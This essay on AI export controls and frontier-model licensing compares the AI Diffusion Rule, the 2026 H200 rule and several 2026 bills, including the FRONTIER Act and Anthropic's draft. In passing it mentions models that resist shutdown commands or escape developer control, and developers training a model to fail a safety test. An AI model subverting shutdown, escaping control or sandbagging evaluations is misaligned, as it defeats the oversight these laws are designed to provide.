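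Suppose writing a formula costs $10 million more than announcing that officials will judge each application, and the formula saves $20,000 in lawyers' and officials' time on each decision. The formula recovers its extra cost after 500 decisions. BIS estimated that the AI Diffusion Rule would lead to 800 more submissions, and that the H200 rule would lead to 100 a year. If the first figure is also annual, 500 decisions would take under eight months under the AI Diffusion Rule and five years under the H200 rule. On this argument, a formula suits chip exports, which involve thousands of similar sales, better than frontier model releases, since a handful of developers release only a few models each year.

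A fixed rule must also stay in force long enough to justify the work of writing it. BIS worked on the AI Diffusion Rule for about a year with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. It abandoned the rule before anyone had to comply, so by Kaplow's measure nearly all of that work was wasted.

Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to obey a rule than a standard, because they can easily find out what the rule requires before they act. A chip exporter can easily find out what a TPP ceiling requires, but not what the "knowledge" test requires.

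### Favour, lobbying and small firms

Two buyers in the same circumstances get the same licensing decision under a formula, and a buyer that is refused can check the calculation. An applicant under case-by-case review may never learn whether a rival got better terms, or why.

A firm has less to gain from lobbying over a rule than over its own licence. If Nvidia had persuaded the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to raise a limit in the AI Diffusion Rule, AMD would have benefited as well, whereas a licence benefits only the firm that holds it. Firms still lobby over rules, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied unsuccessfully against this one before BIS issued it, according to Fortune (2025). A published rule also gives opponents specific terms to respond to. BIS had received 67 public comments on the AI Diffusion Rule by mid-May 2025.

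Supporters expect rules to help small firms most, because a small firm can look up a number but can't afford to keep lobbyists in Washington. This benefit depends on how complicated the rule is. Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, showed that a more detailed rule can separate harmful from harmless conduct more accurately but is harder to understand, so some people will choose not to learn it. A complex rule can therefore favour large firms almost as much as discretion does, since they can spread the cost of lawyers over more sales.

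### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt so far to control the world's supply of AI computing power by formula. The Export Control Reform Act requires rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to be "transparent, predictable, and timely" and to have "the flexibility to be adapted". BIS quoted both phrases in the Diffusion Rule's introduction and used the first to justify giving firms 120 days to comply.

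BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to every country. The requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some less powerful chips with high performance for their area. How a buyer fared then depended on where it was located and where its parent company had its headquarters.

Buyers from the United States and 18 listed allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips under a licence exception. They had to certify, among other things, that they wouldn't pass the chips to companies from outside the group. For Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, BIS kept its presumption of denial. Every other country fell into a middle group, which included close partners of the United States such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel (Fortune, 2025).

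Although any company could look up its group, no country could have predicted which group BIS would put it in, because officials had to judge whether it met broad criteria. BIS said it chose the 18 allies because their governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from leaking to other countries and their firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests.

#### Limits on quantity

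Most of the formula applied to the middle group. The law firm Perkins Coie equates the rule's national limit of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. The table converts the other limits at the same rate.

| Buyer in the middle group | Limit (million TPP) | High-end chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country to the end of 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
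| The same, if the country's government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 | 100,000 |
| Pre-approved national operator, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Pre-approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

A Polish company that wanted 1,500 chips could work out that they came to 23.7 million TPP, below the limit for small orders. Its supplier could ship them without a licence if the buyer certified that it was within its yearly limit and the supplier notified BIS. But this exception didn't cover sales through distributors, so it was less useful to small buyers that don't deal directly with a manufacturer.

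If the company wanted 2,000 chips, it would need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS would presume approval until Poland's allocation of 790 million TPP ran out, and would refuse after that. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* included a dashboard of how much each country had used. But buyers shared the allocation, so a company planning a purchase for 2026 couldn't know how much its rivals would leave. It couldn't easily reserve a share early either, because each application needed a purchase order and licences would generally last only a year. A shared limit gives firms a fixed number to plan around, but also a reason to apply before their rivals do.

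#### Pre-approved data centre operators

Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become validated end users, and chips sent to them didn't count towards the national limits. BIS offered "universal" status to operators from the United States and the 18 allies, which would let them build in any country outside the embargoed group. Operators with this status could put at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied group and at most 7% in any one country there. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

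An American operator with a million high-end chips could therefore place up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 could go to the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country. The 70,000 limit is higher than the 50,000 available to all ordinary licence applicants in that country combined.

BIS said it would decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, "as appropriate", and would add no conditions beyond the published ones. Operators from the middle group could seek only "national" status, and needed it separately for each country. BIS set no deadline for decisions on national status. It could add conditions based on the location's risks, and could ask the host government for assurances first.

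Both kinds of applicant had to satisfy officials on matters that required judgment. An operator needed either a good record or "a credible plan" for security, compliance with export law and respect for human rights. It could read the security standards in advance, but it couldn't tell from them whether officials would find its plan credible.

BIS forecast how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models, then set the limits for national operators about 12 months behind that forecast. The limits rise eightfold between the start of 2025 and 2027. BIS wrote on its public information page that this three-year schedule was meant to "give predictability to industry". It published no limits for later years and planned to review the limits annually. Data centres often take about two years to build, so an operator breaking ground in early 2026 would not have known what limit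 would apply when it opened in 2028.

#### Model weights

BIS also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers set a computing budget before training, so they could tell in advance whether a model would exceed that threshold. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could still store such weights anywhere outside the embargoed countries, in facilities that met BIS's security conditions. Companies from other countries faced a presumption of denial.

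BIS exempted closed models no more capable than the best model whose weights anyone could download. A developer couldn't predict whether its model would qualify, because that depended on which model weights its competitors published and on a comparison across "widely used benchmarks". The developer could classify the model itself using government guidance or ask BIS to do so. BIS described training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they became available.

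The rule's outcome was therefore easiest to work out for small buyers, companies from allied countries and embargoed destinations. Companies from the middle group of countries that wanted to build at scale still depended on officials' judgement, and the rule changed their access most.

### A predictable rule can still be a bad one

The industry objected mainly to how much the rule restricted. In a statement Nvidia published in January 2025, Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages and an attempt to "rig market outcomes and stifle competition". He argued that it would do nothing for American security and would weaken American companies abroad. The chipmakers' and toolmakers' trade associations, SIA and SEMI, wrote to President Biden to complain, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move Lauds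 Trump Actions* (2025).

Finkle objected that BIS had drafted the rule "in secret and without proper legislative review", but didn't ask for a more predictable regime or propose a better formula. A supporter of published rules could accept that objection, because a firm can't plan around a rule that officials write in secret. Finkle's claim that BIS would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs was less fair, because BIS exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, unless they were going to embargoed countries or to companies from those countries.

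The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *The Parting Blow*, pointed out a clearer fault, the "one across-the-board allocation for every country". India, with more than 1.4 billion people, would have had the same basic allocation as Iceland, with about 400,000. Indian companies could have predicted this exactly, but that wouldn't have got them any more chips. Once India's allocation ran out, ordinary applicants there would have faced certain refusal, which in the earlier example produced more substitutes than any uncertain regime. A badly designed rule can therefore do more harm than unpredictable case-by-case decisions would.

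Supporters of rules can reply that a bad formula should be replaced with a better one. Anyone who read the national limits could find the flaw and object before the rule took effect. If officials had kept Indian purchases equally low through hundreds of separate refusals, the pattern would have been much harder for outsiders to see.

This is a good reply, but it conflicts with Kydland and Prescott's argument, because firms have less reason to trust a rule that the government can correct quickly. However, if changes take two years, mistakes take that long to fix, and BIS expected the clusters used for frontier models to grow several times over in that time. The case for locking in rules is therefore weaker for numerical limits, which go out of date, than for a promise to leave existing permissions alone. That promise matters most to firms that have already invested, and it doesn't depend on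 a forecast of how fast AI will advance.

Specialists also misjudged how long the AI Diffusion Rule would last. On 30 January 2025, ten days after President Trump took office, the law firm Gibson Dunn advised companies to start preparing for the rule, because the concerns behind it would "continue to motivate Trump Administration officials" (*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, 2025). Fifteen weeks later, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. A company that followed the advice would have spent money preparing for limits that never applied to it.

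## The case for case-by-case judgement

The AI Diffusion Rule would have given India the same basic chip allocation as Iceland, because officials set the number before anyone in either country had applied. Officials reviewing an actual Indian application would have been unlikely to make that mistake. Supporters of case-by-case licensing think published criteria tend to go wrong like this because the people who write them can't foresee which facts will matter. They would prefer officials to decide after seeing each applicant's plans, customers and security arrangements.

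### Deciding with more facts

In the earlier example of ten cloud companies, a published rule that picked the right six brought a combined gain of $300 million, against $273 million under a year-long review. If the rule wrongly rejects one of the six, perhaps because its parent company is based in a country the rule excludes, the gain falls to $250 million and review does better. Or suppose the rule accepts all six, plus a seventh that lets a hostile army use its cluster. Leaving aside the seventh company's profit, review does better if keeping the army off that cluster is worth more than $27 million to the licensing country.

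Officials have to decide quickly as well as correctly. If they take three years, the gain from case-by-case review falls to $225 million, which is less than the gain from the fixed rule even if the rule wrongly refuses one company.

Lawyers call a rule overinclusive if it forbids harmless conduct and underinclusive if it permits harmful conduct. Kaplow distinguished how detailed a law is from whether officials decide its content before or after people act. For example, BIS could have scaled each country's allocation to its population, and firms could still have calculated it in advance. The argument for discretion is therefore weak where a longer formula would fix either problem, but much stronger where a decision depends on facts that nobody could have listed beforehand, such as a data centre manager's ties to a military supplier.

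### Few cases, unlike one another

Kaplow's cost argument favours standards when cases are few, because under a standard officials only have to work out answers for cases that arise. The formula in the earlier example cost an extra $10 million to write and saved $20,000 on each decision. Suppose five frontier developers each release four models a year, and technical progress makes the formula obsolete after two years. Officials would use it 40 times and recover only $800,000 of the extra cost.

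The formula would pay for itself if it saved $250,000 on each decision, which is possible because a thorough review of a frontier model could easily cost more. But it would save little if officials still had to examine each model, and they might have to because frontier models differ in important ways. One developer may publish its weights while another keeps them private, and two models trained with the same amount of computing may have very different skills.

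Regulators also tend to learn what to forbid from accidents. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher (2025) use this example in *Governing AI R&D* to argue that waiting for a catastrophe before regulating AI may be too late. Officials who act before accidents happen have little experience on which to base criteria, so at first they may have to judge whatever evidence each developer brings.

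### Lines that firms can see

When the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its policy on Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). His remark supports frequent revision of published rules as much as it supports discretion. Discretion has the advantage only when technology changes faster than officials can agree on a new numerical limit.

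A training compute threshold can go out of date without anyone noticing. Suppose a government reviews models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers then find a way to match their performance with a fifth of the compute. A model as capable as those the government meant to review could then be trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and escape review. An official with discretion could review it anyway.

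Firms may also arrange their business to stay just inside a published limit. If a rule lets each buyer have 1,700 chips without a licence, a buyer that wants 5,000 can set up three companies. If the government then counts companies with the same owner as one buyer, the buyer can use independent middlemen instead. An official with discretion who sees three orders going to the same building can refuse all three without waiting for a new rule.

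Case-by-case judgement only works if officials see the orders. A vague test for who needs a licence would leave many exporters unsure whether to apply, so even supporters of discretion usually need a fairly clear rule on who must apply.

### Conditions and bargaining

Officials reviewing an application can attach conditions that suit the buyer. A cloud company that rents out chips may need to screen its customers, while a bank that runs the same chips only for its own work has no outside users to screen. A single condition for everyone would either burden the bank needlessly or leave the cloud company's customers unscreened. A detailed rule could set separate conditions for banks and cloud companies, but it would need more categories as buyers became more varied.

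A government that can still refuse a licence can ask for something in return for granting it. Washington would have had less to trade for Chinese rare earth magnets in 2025 if a fixed rule had already guaranteed Chinese customers access to chip-design software. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* expected BIS to grant H200 licences "as long as the current thaw in US-China trade relations persists". A buyer's chances of getting the chips therefore depended partly on diplomacy it couldn't influence.

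Governments can use this leverage for purposes that have little to do with security. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to "approved customers" in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Export Control Reform Act forbids charging fees to consider licence applications. ArentFox Schiff suggest that the 25% tariff on these chips, announced alongside the January rule, may have been a way to collect the money without breaking that law.

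Kydland and Prescott's argument counts against conditions that officials add after a company has paid. A company that learns the conditions before it buys its chips can decide whether the deal is still worthwhile. Supporters of case-by-case judgement can therefore defend broad discretion over whether to grant a licence without defending a power to change its conditions later.

### The January 2026 rule, step by step

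BIS's January rule attaches fixed conditions to a discretionary decision. An American exporter that wants to sell H200s to a cloud company in China, for example, has to go through the following steps.

| Step | What the exporter must show | Can it tell in advance whether it will pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Yes, from the data sheet |
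| Volume | Exports of the chip to China and Macau amount to no more than 50% of US sales | Mostly, from sales records |
| US supply | The exports won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers | Partly, because new orders may arrive |
| Buyer | No military use, customer screening, a list of certain remote users, physical security | Partly, because it relies on what the buyer discloses |
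| Testing | An independent US laboratory confirms the specifications | Mostly, but BIS can disqualify the laboratory |
| Decision | BIS and other agencies weigh the application | No |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, and it often limits how fast an AI model can run. BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that meet both limits.

The volume cap covers computing power sold since the chip first went on sale to American customers. If American customers have received 400,000 H200s, no more than 200,000 can go to China and Macau. A chip designed only for China has no American sales, so its limit is zero. BIS also said the policy covers chips that were already on sale in the US when it published the rule. Together, these conditions make it pointless to design a new chip for China with a TPP just under 21,000. Because they are published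 criteria, they show that careful drafting can discourage some of the behaviour that worries supporters of discretion.

The condition on US supply still applies after a licence is approved. The exporter must hold back licensed chips if shipping them would delay an existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips. A Chinese buyer whose supplier has a licence could therefore still have its order delayed in favour of American customers.

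The exporter must also collect information from its customer. If the Chinese company rents out computing power, the exporter must list intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. It must also describe how the company will screen customers and guard the site, and confirm that no military user will get remote access. BIS said it would routinely check the accuracy of relevant parts of these certifications.

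The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the US, test the chips there, and have no financial interest in the sale. It has to review every shipment, though it can test a sample of them. BIS can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason". Exporters using that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they tell BIS they have chosen another.

A Chinese company's data centre in China can get case-by-case review, but its data centre in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. To qualify for case-by-case review, the chips must also ship from the US. ArentFox Schiff points out that an exporter whose chips are made abroad would have to import them and pay the 25% tariff before sending them to China.

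An exporter that meets all these conditions gets a case-by-case review but may not get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't explain in the rule how officials will weigh the considerations against each other. The rule sets no deadline for a decision and creates no appeal, so applicants must rely on the general procedures in the export regulations. If an exporter doesn't supply the certifications or commit to supplying them before export, its application goes back to a presumption of denial.

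BIS estimated that the 100 extra applications it expected each year would take 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes each. This seems far too low if it is meant to include gathering the evidence. ArentFox Schiff expected licences to go to exporters "with the courage and wherewithal to apply", which suggests that the burden may discourage smaller exporters.

### Judging a model in stages

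The main proposal for case-by-case licensing of AI models is approval regulation, under which a developer must convince a regulator that its model is safe before going ahead. Mark and Scher apply this to training a model, releasing its weights, and offering access through an API, which lets customers use a model running on someone else's computers.

The developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer claiming that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon would need to show that the model did badly on relevant tests, that the testers had drawn out its full abilities, and that customers couldn't easily add the missing skills. Officials could reject the safety case if any part of this argument was weak. A published rule could require a low score on a particular test, but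 a developer might then train the model to fail that test without making it any safer.

Mark and Scher take parts of the system from three existing regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration monitors a drug from early research through clinical trials and after approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor, a licence to run it, and features that prevent accidents. For AI, Mark and Scher suggest equivalents such as disconnecting a system from outside networks and preventing anyone from copying its weights out of the building.

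One proposal would have developers make a safety case for release before development starts. An early review can make investment more attractive, even though it adds another hurdle. Suppose training a model costs $100 million. The model will earn $150 million if officials approve its release and nothing if they refuse, and the developer puts the chance of approval at 60%. If officials review only the finished model, the developer expects to lose $10 million by training it, so it doesn't.

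Now suppose officials first review the plan, which costs the developer $2 million, and identify three quarters of the projects they would later refuse. Three in ten projects stop there, before the developer has paid for training. In millions of dollars, its expected profit is:

0.6 × 150 − 0.7 × 100 − 2 = 18

The developer now goes ahead with its application, although officials approve the same share of projects in the end. The benefit disappears if the first review is a formality, or if officials feel free to ignore it later. Mark and Scher advise regulators to specify a developer's "entitlement" to build a model and when it begins.

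### Permits under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to license less powerful systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would immediately stop work on "advanced" systems, defined as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. Work could resume once the department was fully staffed and had clear rules, and a company would then need a charter to build or sell such systems.

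Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public deployment. A scientific and technical board would advise the department. Under an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, officials would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a command to shut down. Officials could then require changes to a model that a simpler law might make them refuse.

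Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, writes that the secretary in charge of the department would have "total authority" over which systems count as advanced and could move the threshold as technology advances. The secretary's office would also have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, including their data centres.

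The power to change the threshold would let the department respond to more efficient training methods without waiting for Congress. It would also make the threshold less useful for planning. A developer could begin a training run of 8 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, and find before finishing that the secretary had lowered it to 5 × 10^24. A clause exempting runs already under way would solve this, but it would also cover some risky models.

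The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give officials less freedom. It defines advanced AI as a system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to a summary by the website Congress Docket. Developers would get more warning of a change, but officials would have to wait for Congress even if they all agreed the number was out of date.

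Another part of the Sanders and Casar bill, which depends less on officials' judgement, would ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this would outlaw models already in use, because the bill's sponsors say that today's models can automate research. Criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. Supporters of case-by-case review could also object that a flat ban on a trait seems to leave officials no way to permit a system whose developer has made it safe.

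Cappelletti (2026) reported that Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, after Democrats had won a majority for the next Congress, Wilkins wrote that the bill was gaining support but that moderate Democrats might not back it.

### Favouritism and delay

Officials with discretion can favour a well-connected applicant or put off deciding a difficult application. Supporters of case-by-case judgement can answer these objections by calling for written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal.

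If officials have to give reasons, a company refused a licence can compare its case with a rival's. Published reasons also help later applicants predict how officials will treat them. But some refusals rest on secret intelligence, and detailed reasons can show the next applicant how to disguise a sale. A government could give the company a summary and show the full reasons only to an appeal body with security clearance, though this would do less to help other applicants plan.

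In the example of the ten cloud companies, a deadline that shortens the review from a year to six months raises the combined gain from $273 million to $286 million, recovering about half of the money lost to the delay. But officials need enough staff to meet the deadline. Suppose a team can decide two applications a week, or 104 a year. If 150 arrive in a year, 46 remain at the end of it, and the next applicant waits about 23 weeks before anyone opens its file. Automatic approval at the deadline would protect applicants from this wait, but officials who were short of time might start refusing anything complicated.

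AI developers may find even an efficient regulator slow. Mark and Scher support approval regulation but concede that administrative procedure may be too burdensome for it, because AI advances faster than agencies usually work.

Congress has exempted export controls from the usual provisions for judicial review, so a meaningful appeal against a chip decision would probably need new legislation. The First Amendment may give model developers a stronger position. Mark and Scher describe a challenge by an academic, Bernstein, to a US requirement for a licence to export encryption software. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that the requirement restrained speech in advance, although later decisions left the status of software unsettled. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept approval regulation for AI even if the First Amendment covers it, partly because its procedures would protect developers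 who object to a decision. A licensing law that did not require reasons, set deadlines or allow appeals would be harder to defend on that ground.

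## The case for rules with a limited power to intervene

Requiring officials to give reasons, meet deadlines and allow appeals can make licensing decisions fairer, but developers still have to wait for a decision. Several 2026 proposals in Washington would have let developers release models without prior approval as long as they followed published rules. Officials could stop a particular model only for a reason named in the law, and a court could overrule them.

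When officials do nothing, a licensing law keeps a harmless model off the market, while the middle view leaves a dangerous one in use. The middle view therefore suits dangers that officials can spot in time and still stop.

### Four proposals from 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drafted its own bill and confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating the draft among lawmakers. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to block the model.

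Independent evaluators registered with the department would assess developers periodically and report any such threat within 72 hours. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that the 72 hours would run from the end of the assessment, so an evaluator who saw a danger early could take much longer than that to report it.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the senators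 were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It uses the same two figures as Anthropic's draft but covers more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use without going to a judge first.

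In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also slow the use of AI to build better AI by making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Appeal | If officials do nothing |
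|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent threat of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to over 50 people | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | 72 hours for the evaluator's report; none reported for the judge | A court decides from the start | The model stays in use |
| Senate draft | Officials judge a model unsafe | The government, with details unsettled | None reported | Federal court | The release apparently goes ahead |
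| FRONTIER Act, July text | "Imminent catastrophic risk", with the same two figures | The Commerce Secretary | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable | A hearing, then federal court | The model stays in use, and any existing order lapses |
| Amodei's waiting period | A developer wants a much stronger model to help build the next | The law fixes the wait | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | Not specified | The wait presumably ends by itself |

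None of these was law by early December 2026. Anthropic's bill was a draft that still needed a sponsor, and Amodei had published principles without bill text. The Senate talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that Trahan had since revised the bill, but that Obernolte hadn't formally joined the new version. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

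Hashim and colleagues also describe two newer bills that would give officials more power. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, as ordinary licensing does. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary block models that fall short of official safety standards. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

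### An emergency order, day by day

Suppose officials conclude that a model already on sale is about to be used in a major cyberattack. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger left no time for that, the Secretary could explain why in writing and act at once.

The Secretary would then serve a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. It must describe what creates the risk and what would end the order, including any fix the developer could make. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.

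A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the developer asked for a hearing and the Secretary never ruled, the Secretary couldn't make the order final or issue another provisional order on the same facts. Slow officials would therefore lose their power over the model, whereas under most licensing laws they could keep an applicant waiting.

A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or lacks a legal basis. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Courts generally can't review a provisional order before a final one is issued, so a developer might spend 45 days under an order that no judge has examined.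 Anthropic's draft would protect the developer better by keeping the model on sale until a judge ruled, but it would also keep a dangerous model on sale during that time.

The July text also limits how officials can change the rules. They would normally have to invite public comment before changing a regulation, which they don't have to do for chip controls. The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that threshold with at least 180 days' notice, but couldn't lower it. A developer could therefore start a training run just below the threshold without fearing that officials would lower it before the run ended. Officials could do that under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

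The disadvantage is that the threshold couldn't come down as training became more efficient. The Secretary couldn't suspend a dangerous model below it, even in an emergency, unless the model derived from one already under an order.

### Which uncertainty the limits remove

Bernanke's bad news principle implies that limiting how long officials can stop a project should encourage investment, because it makes the worst outcome less bad. Suppose the FRONTIER Act's time limits applied to the cloud company from the earlier example, whose $100 million cluster is worth $150 million with a licence. A provisional order followed by one final order would stop the cluster for at most 135 days. If the cluster earns its $150 million evenly over four years, it would still be worth about $136 million after such a suspension. The company would make a profit even then, so it would build today however likely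 it thought the suspension was.

Renewals weaken this protection. A final order with four renewals could keep the cluster idle for 495 days in total, which would wipe out the profit. The company therefore needs to believe that officials will find it hard to justify repeated renewals.

Time limits on suspensions also protect AI models less than data centres, because models go out of date sooner. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and earns $150 million evenly over one year before a better one replaces it. The same 135-day suspension would cut its income to about $95 million, and the developer would lose money. A model developer might therefore hesitate to invest when facing the risk of a suspension that a chip buyer could survive.

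The FRONTIER Act reduces uncertainty about timing more than about the criteria. A developer knows how long an order may last, but officials still have to judge whether a catastrophic risk is "imminent". Anthropic's draft has the same problem. It leaves open how long the judge will take, but this matters less because the model stays on sale in the meantime.

Anthropic's draft would go furthest to reduce the risk of reversal, because it would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. Anthropic's recent experience may explain that clause. The company said that US export restrictions halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 and that it restored access on 1 July. Other bills would let more officials intervene. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal that would let the Department of Homeland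 Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. If Congress passed it alongside the FRONTIER Act, two departments could stop the same model under different tests.

The Senate draft would leave the most uncertainty about the criteria. A duty to take reasonable steps is a standard, so a developer might not learn whether its precautions were enough until officials or a court had judged them. The right to sue would help the developer correct a mistaken decision but wouldn't make decisions easier to predict.

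Amodei's waiting period would delay developers, but they could plan for it. They could keep working with their older models in the meantime, much as the firm in Jeon's model can build during a ban of known length. If a developer produced a much stronger model every three months, a 90-day wait would leave it almost always using the previous one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself.

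Developers would still have to work out when the waiting period applied. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a limit on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica considers short delays to complete safety tests a reasonable compromise, but is less convinced by proposals to require months of public use first, because public use may not reveal the risks of giving a model access to a company's research tools.

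No American law can remove the risk that a foreign government will block a chip or model, but Congress can override state laws. Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER Act would both override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in place, so developers would still face the risk of states adding requirements.

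### Private certifiers and protection from lawsuits

A government could also leave most of the judgement to private certifiers. It would license organisations to write safety standards and check whether developers meet them. A developer could choose a certifier, meet its standards and receive a certificate that gave it a safe harbour, meaning protection from certain lawsuits if its model later caused harm. A developer without a certificate could still release its model, but would face ordinary liability.

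Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and earns $150 million, but an accident could lead to a lawsuit costing $200 million. Without a certificate, the worst outcome is a loss of $150 million. If a $5 million certificate blocked the lawsuit, the developer would earn $45 million even after an accident. The benefit comes from making the worst case milder, as with a time limit on suspensions.

Certification would reduce uncertainty about the criteria and timing, because a developer could read a certifier's standards in advance and switch certifiers if one was slow. Some risk of reversal would remain. The FRONTIER Act uses licensed verifiers but gives developers no safe harbour. It would require officials to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. If a safe harbour depended on such a licence, a developer could lose its protection even if it had done nothing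 wrong.

The same freedom to choose a certifier lets developers look for a lenient one. Lorica compares private testers with the credit rating agencies that took payment from banks before the financial crisis and gave top ratings to many risky mortgage securities. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That rule would stop a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but the evaluator would still want to be hired again. Lorica prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long studied how products fail and tests them against independent standards.

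A safe harbour also gives a developer less reason to do more than the standard requires, even if it knows of a danger the certifier missed. The FRONTIER Act would protect the verifiers themselves from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. It would therefore have to rely on the threat of losing their licences to keep them careful. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the largest developers would need an assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months, so a new model could be released between assessments.

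### Licences enforced inside the chip

Export officials have little control over a chip once it is abroad, but its designer could build some controls into it. A small secure processor on each chip could check a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, before letting the chip run at full speed.

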